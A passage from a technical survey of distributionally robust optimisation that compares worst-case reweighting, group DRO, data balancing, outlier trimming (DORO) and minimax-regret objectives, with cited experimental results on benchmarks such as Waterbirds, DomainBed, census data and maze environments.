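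Suppose the adversary can multiply an example's weight by at most five, as in CVaR over the worst fifth of examples. It gives the maximum weight to every misclassified example, so a classifier with an average error rate of 4% has a worst-case error rate of 20%, and one with an average of 6% has a worst case of 30%. With a KL radius of 0.5 instead, the worst-case error rates are about 35% and 40%. In both cases, the classifier with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error.

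The general proof works because the 0-1 loss has only two values. Since $f$ is convex, giving unequal weights to two errors uses up some of the radius without raising the expected loss. The adversary therefore gives every error the same weight $a$, and for an error rate $e$ it makes $a$ as large as the limit allows:

$$e\,f(a)+(1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-ae}{1-e}\right)\le\rho.$$

The worst-case error rate, $ae$, depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate, $e$, and rises with $e$ until it reaches 100%. Beyond that point, all classifiers have the same worst-case error rate. For example, if the adversary's reweighting is capped at $a = 5$, ordinary error rates of 25% and 40% both give a worst-case error rate of 100%.

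The CVaR guarantee for unknown groups looks less impressive for error rates, because the overall error rate already limits the error rate of any large group. If the overall error rate is 4%, no group that makes up at least a fifth of the data can have an error rate above 20%, however the classifier was trained.

The ranking can also be wrong. Suppose the classifier with 4% error makes all its mistakes in a group that forms 5% of the data, so its error rate there is 80%. The other classifier has a 6% error rate in every group. A designer who worries about the small group would choose the second classifier, but the first ranks higher under the f-divergence adversary.

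### What changes with a surrogate loss

Practitioners rarely train classifiers on the 0-1 loss, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged. They instead minimise a smoother surrogate, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues extend their argument to surrogates in two ways.

One theorem assumes unlimited data and a model class that contains every possible function, and covers the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses, among others. At least one DRO solution then predicts the most probable label under the *training* distribution at every input, as ERM does. Any other solution can differ only on inputs to which the adversary gives no weight. To see why, suppose an input's label is positive 70% of the time and the classifier predicts negative. Seven tenths of these examples have a high loss and three tenths a low one. Reversing the prediction swaps those shares, which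 leaves the adversary fewer high losses to upweight, so the worst-case loss can't rise.

The other theorem covers finite data and any differentiable model with a single output, including a deep network. It shows that a stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, one that rises faster where the original loss is already high. The KL adversary gives a neat example. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the model's score multiplied by the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$. The logistic loss then changes as follows:

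$$\log(1+e^{-m})\quad\longrightarrow\quad \tau\,(1+e^{-m})^{1/\tau}.$$

At $\tau=1$ the new loss is the exponential loss plus a constant. The exponential loss is a standard choice for fitting a classifier to the training distribution, and it is more sensitive to outliers than the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues conclude that the adversary is likely to do a classifier more harm than good.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that nothing in the objective is designed to protect a minority's accuracy. When the model class can't represent the ideal classifier, two surrogate losses may produce different classifiers, and the steeper loss may happen to serve a minority better. In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, the χ² adversary kept the minority's accuracy from collapsing.

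The argument is also weaker for regression, where training and testing use the same loss. A steeper loss can then provide real robustness to changes in the data, although outliers remain a danger. The earlier two-group example, which used squared losses, showed this.

The theorems do not cover Wasserstein adversaries either. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) reports a squared loss 9.7% below ERM's on unshifted test data. The improvement fell to 4.8% when the probability of a shift was 0.25. This pattern looks more like the benefit of regularisation than protection against the shift. In simulations of a stock-ordering problem, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* found that DRO could slightly improve on ERM, but did worse when the designer greatly overstated the shift.

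### Giving the adversary structure

Hu and colleagues attribute the equivalence with ERM to the adversary's freedom to weight every example separately. They propose that the designer sort the data into groups and that the adversary change only the groups' proportions. This is group DRO with an f-divergence limit on how far the proportions may move. Under this limit, a classifier that concentrates its errors in one group has a higher worst-case error than one that spreads the same number evenly, so the equivalence no longer holds.

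The experiments used linear classifiers on eight datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5 and 50 random splits of the data. The results below are error rates in per cent for predicting income, recognising letters and classifying satellite images. In these results, the groups are the classes, and the worst case is over changes in how common each class is.

| Training | Income, ordinary | Income, worst case | Letters, ordinary | Letters, worst case | Satellite, ordinary | Satellite, worst case |
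|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 30.4 | 14.3 | 36.6 | 25.2 | 39.5 |
| Adversary reweights examples | 15.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 34.7 | 30.8 | 47.9 |
| Adversary reweights classes | 18.7 | 19.1 | 19.3 | 22.5 | 32.2 | 39.6 |

Reweighting classes lowered the worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets, all except the satellite images, but it usually raised the ordinary error. The test favours this method because training and evaluation used the same groups and radius.

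Training against the adversary that reweights individual examples gave a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets. By the 0-1 theorem, its worst-case error over the KL ball, the set of distributions DRO was meant to cover, therefore can't have been lower than ERM's.

Hu and colleagues' result therefore counts against one kind of adversary. It does not apply to group DRO, and it applies only partly to P-DRO and RP-DRO, because their trained networks tend to give similar examples similar weights.

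### Different weights, same trained model

A separate objection to group DRO is that its training can end at the same solution as ERM. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study generalised reweighting, their name for all methods that train on a weighted average of the losses and may change the weights at each step. These methods include ERM, fixed weights, group DRO and the f-divergence adversaries. The paper proves that a model with more parameters than training examples can reach the ERM solution whatever the weights are.

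In a small case, a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and trains with squared error on two examples: $x_1=(1,0,1)$ with $y_1=1$, and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with $y_2=-1$. Infinitely many parameter vectors fit both, including $(0,-2,1)$. But each gradient step adds some multiple of $x_1$ and some multiple of $x_2$, so the parameters always have the form $ax_1+bx_2$. The only vector of that form that fits both examples is $x_1-x_2=(1,-1,0)$. The weights the worst-case player puts on the examples therefore affect the path and speed of training, but not the final parameters.

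The argument requires linearly independent inputs and a training loss that goes to zero, which happens if the learning rate is small and each example's weight settles at a positive value. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The gap between the reweighted and ERM networks' predictions at any test input of bounded size shrinks to zero as the width grows.

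Classification is slightly different because the logistic loss never reaches zero. The parameters of a linear classifier grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which keeps the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. For a large margin $m$, the loss is about $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by five has the same effect as reducing the margin by about 1.6, since $5e^{-m} \approx e^{-(m-1.6)}$. This reduction becomes negligible as the margins grow.

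Regularisation helps only if it makes the model fit the training data noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues analyse a penalty that pulls the parameters towards their starting values. If the regularised network's squared loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the wide limit. They illustrate this with a linear model and six handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters, and a weak penalty made no difference. A penalty 100 times stronger kept the training loss above zero, and the three methods produced different models.

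This agrees with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that group DRO needed strong regularisation or early stopping. It is less clear how much the theorems explain about ordinary networks, which are neither linear nor extremely wide and may stop training long before the limit. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions.

They also suggest ways to avoid this result. Training reaches a different solution with more data, a better starting point or a loss with a heavier tail. If the loss at large margins is $1/m$, multiplying it by five has the same effect as dividing the margin by five, and this effect doesn't fade as the margin grows.

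### Balanced data and retrained last layers

Removing examples also avoids the theorem, because it sets their weights to zero. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested this on four benchmarks. They cut every group to the size of the smallest and trained with ordinary ERM. They also tried keeping all the data and sampling the groups equally often. For each method and benchmark, they searched 50 combinations of settings, with five runs each, and chose models by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data.

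The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how many points the average dropped when it included only models with a weak penalty on large parameters and no early stopping.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 9.4 |
| Equal sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 12.0 |
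| Equal group sizes | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 10.3 |

The last column broadly supports the theory. Group DRO and equal sampling depended heavily on regularisation, while cutting the data hardly depended on it. But even after the drop, group DRO averaged about 70%, compared with 64% for ERM, so these networks had not all reached the same solution.

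Group DRO's lead over the smaller balanced datasets comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, Group DRO averaged 81.3%, while cutting the groups to equal size averaged 82.2% and made training about seven times faster. For Waterbirds, this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images. That so few images are enough casts some doubt on the benchmark, and Idrissi and colleagues raise the possibility that the tasks are too easy.

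With careful tuning, ERM reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.8% in Sagawa and colleagues' search, so much of the worst-case method's advantage in that earlier comparison came from a weak baseline.

On MultiNLI the adversary added more than eight points. Idrissi and colleagues think this is because the shortcut is mild. Words such as "never" appear in only about 7% of the training pairs, so the model needs other features anyway. Balancing is then a drastic remedy, because cutting each group to the size of the smallest discards 96% of the data. Group DRO can keep all the data and adjust its weights to the losses.

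Refitting only the last layer of an ERM model takes even less compute. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced this method, called deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR roughly matched group DRO in the earlier comparison, but on MultiNLI it scored 74.7%, three points below group DRO.

ERM may learn the right features but give them too little weight. Researchers tested this by replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey. An ordinary ERM model's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a model whose training data contained no birds on unusual backgrounds rose from 38.4% to 94%, so it had learned to recognise the birds but was relying too much on the backgrounds.

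Refitting only the last layer has limits. In an artificial task that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, if the digit always predicted the label in training, the features contained too little information about the vehicle. On ImageNet, refitting the last layer raised the share of decisions based on shape instead of texture from 21% to 34%, while training a whole network on images without natural textures raised it to 81%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that DFR could help the worst group on medical data but still left the model susceptible to shortcuts.

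The most recent comparison qualifies the claim that refitting the last layer works as well as DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used small training sets, mostly of 800 examples, and found that group DRO generally corrected models better than DFR, probably because DFR refits only the last layer while group DRO can change every layer. Group DRO needed more computation, though never more than two hours per run. Two specialised correction methods, RR-ClArC and CFKD, usually did better than either.

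Simpler methods often match group DRO on the standard image benchmarks, but this doesn't hold in every setting. They also still require knowing which groups matter.

### Performance in domains nobody trained on

Users of DRO often hope that it will help in an entirely new setting. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of tests, to examine this for nine training methods. Each of its seven image datasets contains several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A model trains on all but one domain and is tested on the one left out. Group DRO treats the training domains as its groups.

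Every method got the same pretrained networks, data augmentation and number of tuning trials. The researchers ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. When they chose models using only data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% and group DRO 65.5%. No method beat ERM's average by more than a point under this or either of two other ways of choosing models.

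Most of group DRO's deficit comes from one dataset, DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On the other six, the two averages differ by 0.4 points. Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training domains, so a model trained on photographs and paintings has no guarantee on sketches. The result is good evidence against expecting group DRO to help in new domains, but it doesn't test that guarantee.

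Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim that beating ERM is impossible, but later work made it harder. *ERM++* (2023) improved the baseline with further tuning and outperformed all the recent methods it was compared with on DomainBed. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no alternative objective significantly beat ERM overall in either of two settings, and several did significantly worse in one of them. The strongest alternative was ERM++, whose 0.8-point gain was not significant.

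Defenders of structured adversaries can cite the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which acknowledges that well-tuned ERM is hard to beat. Its method, from 2021, learns a generative model of how images vary between training domains and makes the classifier insensitive to those variations. The method improved on earlier ones by up to 30 percentage points. This fits the view in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) that DRO is only as good as its ambiguity set and that designing a useful set remains an open problem.

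### Tabular data and changes in what the inputs mean

Many practical models learn from tables of records, such as census returns, and for these, changing the model may matter more than adding an adversary. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares, on five tabular benchmarks, methods that use no group labels. XGBoost and CatBoost, which combine many decision trees, have no adversary.

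| Method | Mean score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with ERM | 72.14 | 44.67 |
| XGBoost | 72.88 | 46.03 |
| CatBoost | 72.75 | 45.95 |
| CVaR reweighting | 69.10 | 45.62 |
| χ² reweighting | 70.00 | 47.82 |
| KL reweighting | 69.03 | 43.22 |

Only the χ² adversary beat the tree methods on the worst group, by less than two points on average, and it lost almost three points on the mean. Results also varied widely between benchmarks. KL reweighting beat the ERM network's worst-group score by almost 10 points on one benchmark and fell 9 points below it on another.

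A harder problem arises when the relation between inputs and labels changes. Suppose 80% of people with a certain record have a high income in the training region, but only 40% do in the region where the model will be used. Predicting "high" gives error rates of 20% and 60% in the two regions, while predicting "low" gives 80% and 40%. Minimising the larger error leads to "high", as ERM does, although "low" is better in the new region. Including the new region in the ambiguity set doesn't identify it as the one where the model will be used.

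Changes in the relation between inputs and labels are common. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations on census, traffic and taxi data. They looked at 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of these pairs, this kind of change accounted for over half of the fall.

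No method was consistently best. DRO's results varied a lot with its settings. Tree methods were competitive but still lost much of their accuracy. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also describes DRO as ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

Liu and colleagues had more success by adding a missing variable. They trained XGBoost on Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. Adding a variable for how well each person speaks English raised these figures to 81.8% and 79.7%, so much of the apparent change in the relation between the inputs and income had come from leaving that variable out.

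Giving a model information about where each example comes from can also help. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) gave image classifiers a short description of each picture's style. These classifiers usually did better than ones trained with ERM on the pooled data, though the gains were smaller for larger models. A model trained against a worst-case player has to handle every relation between inputs and labels in the ambiguity set, whereas a model with the right extra input can use a different relation in each setting.

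## Noisy data and what the adversary should maximise

Adding a missing variable can make an apparently random outcome predictable, but some errors remain whatever inputs the model has. The adversaries described so far gain from a high loss regardless of its cause. Extra weight can help where the model underfits part of the data, but it is wasted where the labels are wrong or the outcome is partly random, and it may make the model worse elsewhere.

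Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital. In group A, outcomes vary so much that no model can get below a 30% error rate, which the current model already achieves. In group B, the current model has a 20% error rate, but a better one could reach 5%. An adversary that maximises error picks A, where training cannot reduce the error. The worst-case error rate stays at 30% as long as B's is lower, so improving the model on B does not lower the DRO objective. An adversary could instead maximise regret, which is the current loss minus the lowest loss any model in the class could reach on the same data. Regret is zero in A and 15 percentage points in B, so this adversary would pick B.

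Noise can also move the robust solution. In the earlier example with losses $\theta^2$ on A and $(1-\theta)^2$ on B, DRO chose $\theta=0.5$. If A's loss is increased by 0.5 to represent noise that no model can remove, DRO chooses $\theta=0.25$, where the two losses are now equal. B's loss rises from 0.25 to 0.56 only because A's data are noisy. Minimising the larger regret still gives $\theta=0.5$, because the added 0.5 cancels in A's regret.

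### Random labels and the trained adversary

Michel and colleagues tested how label noise affects RP-DRO, whose adversary is a network that predicts each example's weight. They randomised a growing share of the training labels in BiasedSST, their film-review dataset. At 10%, average test accuracy fell from about 85% to 65% under the KL, χ² and CVaR adversaries, whose weights come from a formula, but by only about 5 percentage points under RP-DRO.

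Their explanation is that the formulas treat a mislabelled review and a neglected one the same if they have the same loss, whereas it is harder for a network to "fit to the noise". The results for separate groups are consistent with this. Accuracy in every group fell quickly towards 50%, the level of guessing, under the formula-based adversaries, but much more slowly under RP-DRO.

The gap is large, but it comes from one artificial task, with five runs and a single setting for each method. Every method, including RP-DRO, fell to chance when half the labels were randomised, even though three quarters of the labels would still be correct if the random ones were evenly split between positive and negative. Random errors are also the easiest kind for a network adversary to ignore, because nothing in the text predicts them. If annotators regularly mislabel one dialect as offensive, the errors form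 a pattern that the network can learn, and it may upweight them as it would a neglected group.

Some evidence suggests that upweighting high-loss examples can still help when labels are noisy. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* added 10% and 20% label noise to CIFAR-10. Upweighting the examples with the highest losses still gave better results on out-of-distribution test sets than upweighting random examples or using no DRO. The paper attributes this to wrong labels having erratic losses during training, while neglected groups have consistently high ones. That may be true of some networks, but a fixed wrong label can also produce a high loss on every pass until the network memorises it.

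### Discarding the highest losses first

A more direct remedy is to remove suspected outliers before the adversary chooses its weights. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) first tested whether outliers made DRO unstable. On COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, CVaR and χ² training gave lower accuracy than ERM, and the accuracy fluctuated between passes. The DRO losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working. The team then removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 were gone. Both DRO methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both DRO methods much worse but hardly affected ERM.

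The label-flipping result is the better evidence. Removing the fifth of the data with the highest loss also removes difficult but correct examples, and this would make DRO look better even if the dataset had no errors.

DORO assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution. In each minibatch, it discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest loss and computes the CVaR or χ² objective on the rest. The adversary still maximises the loss, but it can no longer put weight on the discarded examples.

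In the earlier set of 1,000 film reviews, 50 reviews from a neglected group had a loss of 1.5 each and 20 odd reviews had a loss of 3 each. CVaR over the worst 5% puts 40% of its weight on the odd reviews. DORO with $\epsilon=2\%$ discards those 20, so all the weight goes to the neglected group, but with $\epsilon=7\%$ it discards the neglected group too. If the two groups' losses were swapped, DORO with $\epsilon=2\%$ would discard 20 neglected reviews and keep every odd one.

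The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with DORO | χ² | χ² with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

DORO beat the matching DRO method in every comparison, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap on CivilComments and for χ² on CelebA. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's worst-group accuracy between passes fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points, still about twice ERM's 8.6. DORO had an extra setting to tune, and Zhai and colleagues tuned every method using group labels on the validation data. They tried several ways to choose a model without those labels and found none satisfactory.

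The best value of $\epsilon$ on CelebA was 0.5%, and discarding more of the data lowered worst-group accuracy. The smallest of the 16 overlapping groups makes up about 0.8% of the data, so even discarding 0.5% could remove more than half of that group.

Nor does the theory resolve this. One theorem says that the average loss of the worst group is at most three times the DORO objective or

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}},$$

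whichever is larger. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss on clean data. With $\alpha=10\%$ and $\epsilon=1\%$, the expression is about $3.0\sigma$. But no group of that size can have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha\approx3.2\sigma$ anyway, so the theorem adds almost nothing.

It may be impossible to tell a minority from an error using the data alone. Two hospitals could have identical records in which an unusual 2% come from patients with a rare condition at one hospital and from a faulty machine at the other. An algorithm given only the records has to treat both hospitals alike, however it defines an outlier. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside information, such as a second measurement or a few checked labels.

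### Outlier-robust methods since 2025

Recent work separates errors in the training data, which the learner should ignore, from changes after training, which it should prepare for. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) propose that any method handling both should reduce to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers and to ordinary outlier-robust learning when there is no shift. They prove that an earlier outlier-robust version of Wasserstein DRO fails the second requirement, because as its radius shrinks it becomes a variant of CVaR, which gives outliers more weight. They also point out that DORO's guarantees apply to the exact minimiser of its objective, which its algorithm may not find.

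Li and colleagues' own method relies on the equivalence, for some linear models, between a Wasserstein adversary and a norm penalty. This reduces the problem to ordinary regularised training on contaminated data. At each step, the algorithm needs an average of the input vectors with changing coefficients, which it computes with a robust estimator that limits the influence of outliers. For convex losses with bounded slope, and clean inputs with bounded covariance, the error in the worst-case loss is at most of order $\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the contaminated share of the data, so cutting that share to a quarter halves the bound. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to $d/\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of input variables. They call this the first rigorous guarantee with an efficient algorithm for both problems together, but it doesn't extend to neural networks.

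*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends DORO to models that predict how long patients will survive. The standard loss for these models compares each patient with everyone still at risk, so the algorithm can't sort patients by individual loss. It instead keeps two sets of weights, lowering some to limit the influence of suspected outliers and raising others to find the worst subpopulation. When the loss is computed separately for each example, the method reduces to DORO with CVaR.

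In one simulation, 90% of the training patients came from a majority, 8% from a minority and 2% from an outlier distribution. In the worse-off group, the C-index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly, was about 0.55 for a standard model and near 0.70 for the new method with $\epsilon=5\%$. With $\epsilon=0$, results fluctuated widely. The method therefore worked with $\epsilon$ set well above the true outlier rate of 2% but below the minority's share of 8%.

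The gains were less consistent on real patient data with artificial outliers. For linear models on METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset, the worst-group C-index was 0.50 for the standard model, 0.57 for χ² DRO and 0.61 for the new method. On FLC, which links blood proteins to survival, the figures were 0.618, 0.626 and 0.631, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.04 between runs. The new method also predicted survival probabilities on FLC less accurately than the standard model did. Kim and colleagues chose their settings without group labels, using the loss in the tail of the validation data, which makes the METABRIC result more impressive.

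Other papers change the ambiguity set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (Fang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the adversary can change the expected losses of the available decisions, and reports good results for regression with outliers. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) deals with outliers that appear after training, which the adversary should include, and constructs sets that keep the worst case finite even when the loss is unbounded. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds DORO's filter to a Bayesian form of DRO, as an "optimistic" layer on top of the pessimistic one.

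### Regret as the payoff

Trimming limits which examples the adversary can use. Regret changes what it wants. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose the objective

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(\theta)]-\min_{\theta'}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(\theta')]\Big\}.$$

In the main example, the learner estimates a mean under squared error and can answer only 0.3 or 0.6. One source of data always gives 0.1. The other gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5.

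| Estimate | Loss on constant source | Loss on noisy source | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO chooses 0.6 because this reduces the loss on the noisy source by 0.03, even though it raises the loss on the other source by 0.21. Minimax regret chooses 0.3, which is within 0.2 of both means.

Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where DRO seems the better choice. Suppose three models have losses of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) on two distributions. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret picks the second model, although its loss is only 0.01 lower than the third's on the first distribution and 0.5 higher on the second. DRO picks the third. The two rules disagree because of the first model, whose zero loss on the first distribution is the baseline for regret there, and no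 all-round model can match it. Without the first model, minimax regret would also pick the third, so adding an option that neither rule chooses can change which model minimax regret picks.

Minimising worst-case regret has useful guarantees when distributions differ in noise. Suppose the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate with the prediction, and there is a finite list of candidate distributions whose likelihood ratios never exceed $B$. With $n$ training examples, the learned model's regret on every candidate exceeds the best achievable worst-case regret by at most order $B/\sqrt n$. For squared error and a convex class of models, the sampling error shrinks faster, as $B/n$, though the bound can multiply the best achievable worst-case regret by a constant. Even under those conditions, DRO's worst-case loss can't generally approach its optimum faster than about $1/\sqrt n$. Regret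 is easier to estimate than loss because subtracting the best model's loss removes the noise that both models share.

To apply the method, the designer first fits a separate model to each candidate distribution to estimate its lowest achievable loss. The learner and adversary then take turns, with the adversary updating its weights as in group DRO but using regret instead of loss. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of distributions, and the theory requires about $n^2$ rounds. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) addresses this computational problem.

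The lowest achievable loss is hard to estimate. A large network can memorise its training labels, including the noise, which makes the lowest loss look like zero for every group. Regret then equals the loss and no longer protects against noise. Using held-out data avoids this but can overestimate the lowest loss for rare groups. If group B has too few patients to train a good reference model, that model might reach only 18% error when 5% is possible. B's estimated regret would then be 2 points instead of 15, and the adversary would put too little weight on the group that most needs it. Some methods for choosing language-model training text have the same problem when they compare a model's loss with that of a reference model.

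Regret also fails to protect against noise if the adversary can weight every example separately. It could put all its weight on the mislabelled examples, where regret would be high because a different model could predict the wrong labels. The adversary must instead weight whole groups, or use weights that depend only on the inputs, so that correct and incorrect labels are weighted together.

### Adversaries that choose environments

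In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, the adversary can choose the environment. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), it places the walls and the goal in a maze. An adversary that minimises the agent's reward can simply wall off the goal. The agent learns nothing from such a maze, just as the learner gains nothing from group A's irreducible errors.

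Their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the first. The adversary maximises the second agent's reward minus the first's, which estimates regret. An impossible maze gives zero, since both agents fail. The adversary gains only from mazes that the second agent can solve and the first can't, so the mazes become harder as the first agent improves. Agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than those trained on random mazes or against the reward-minimising adversary. But the estimate depends on the second agent's skill, so it is also zero for a solvable maze that neither agent has learned to solve.

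*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal but remains competent. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze, a mouse trained to find cheese may learn to go to the corner instead. When the cheese moves, the mouse still navigates well but goes to the wrong place.

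Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the two goals conflict in a share $\alpha$ of the training mazes, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, the corner-seeking policy can meet this stopping criterion. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case regret can't fail in this way, because an adversary would choose the mazes where the cheese has moved. The policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for any mixture of the available mazes. This guarantee is stronger than the one in the hospital example because the agent sees which maze it is in and can, in principle, act optimally in all of them.

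In two of three small simulated environments, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes learned the wrong goal unless the right and wrong goals conflicted in about 10% of the mazes. In the third, about 1% was enough. The best regret-based method worked in all three environments at every positive share of conflicting mazes tested, down to 0.001%, but it relied on a separate program to compute the exact maximum reward for each maze.

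The results were less reliable when the maximum reward was estimated. In an environment where a mouse collects keys to open chests, the estimate was the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in that maze. The informative mazes had few chests, and high rewards were hard to reach by chance in them, so their regret was underestimated. The same method then did worse than random training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, which is equivalent to assuming correct labels.

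### What would settle the choice

We can't rank these payoffs from the existing experiments, because none compares all the options. Michel and colleagues did not test trimming, Zhai and colleagues did not test a network adversary or regret, and Agarwal and Zhang's results are theoretical. A useful comparison would start with data whose true labels and lowest achievable group losses are known. Researchers would then vary the size of the minority and the rate of label errors separately, including cases where the errors outnumber the minority. Some errors should be random and others should follow a pattern, such as a dialect. Every method should get the same tuning budget and no group labels, and researchers should measure accuracy against the true labels.

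On real data, several annotators could recheck the examples each adversary weights most. If most are mislabelled, that favours trimming or regret. If most are correctly labelled members of a neglected group, trimming would discard the examples the learner most needs. To test regret, researchers could collect extra data from a few rare groups, use it to train a better reference model, and check whether the adversary then picks a different group.

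The choice between loss and regret depends partly on the decision being made, so experiments alone can't settle it. A 30% error rate harms the patients in group A even if no model could do better, so the hospital needs to know the loss when deciding whether to use the model for them at all. Regret is more useful for deciding where further training could help.

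## How strong the adversary should be and how its strength is set

The designer has to decide how strong to make the adversary, whether it maximises loss or regret. The radius limits how far the adversary's distribution may be from the training data. The adversary's capacity limits which distributions within that radius it can represent, so a linear adversary is usually weaker than a large network. A trained adversary's strength also depends on how fully it optimises between the learner's updates, because it needs time to find a damaging distribution.

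The radius may matter less than the adversary's learning rate. P-DRO replaces the radius with a KL penalty. Michel and colleagues varied its settings one at a time on BiasedSST, their film-review dataset, using group labels to decide when to stop training. Changing the penalty by a factor of 100 moved worst-group validation accuracy by less than a point. Changing the adversary's learning rate by the same factor had a larger effect, with accuracy of 45.1% at the lowest rate, 50.4% at the middle one and 38.7% at the highest. Results varied between runs, and only the drop at the highest rate is clear.

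Evidence on how much capacity the adversary should have is mixed. P-DRO did better with a small recurrent network as its adversary than with a much better language model, and ARL did best with a linear adversary. But when Wen and Yang widened GAS-DRO's diffusion model in two steps from half size to full size, the forecaster's average error fell from 0.0178 to 0.0163 and its worst error from 0.0608 to 0.0509. This is probably because GAS-DRO's adversary has to generate realistic data. A larger generator can raise the learner's loss while still fitting the training data, so extra capacity makes it both stronger and more realistic.

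### Exact best responses and simultaneous updates

Let $V(\theta)$ be the highest expected loss the adversary can reach against parameters $\theta$. The most direct way to minimise $V$ is a max-oracle method, which repeatedly finds the adversary's best response and updates the learner against it. In cutting-plane methods, a related approach from operations research, the learner solves its problem against a growing list of worst cases. Kuhn and colleagues report that cutting-plane methods often need very few rounds in practice, but the worst-case bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

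The main attraction of max-oracle methods is that they have guarantees even for non-convex losses, and these guarantees tolerate some error in the best response. Wen and Yang's theorem is an example. It uses a smoothed version of $V$, the Moreau envelope:

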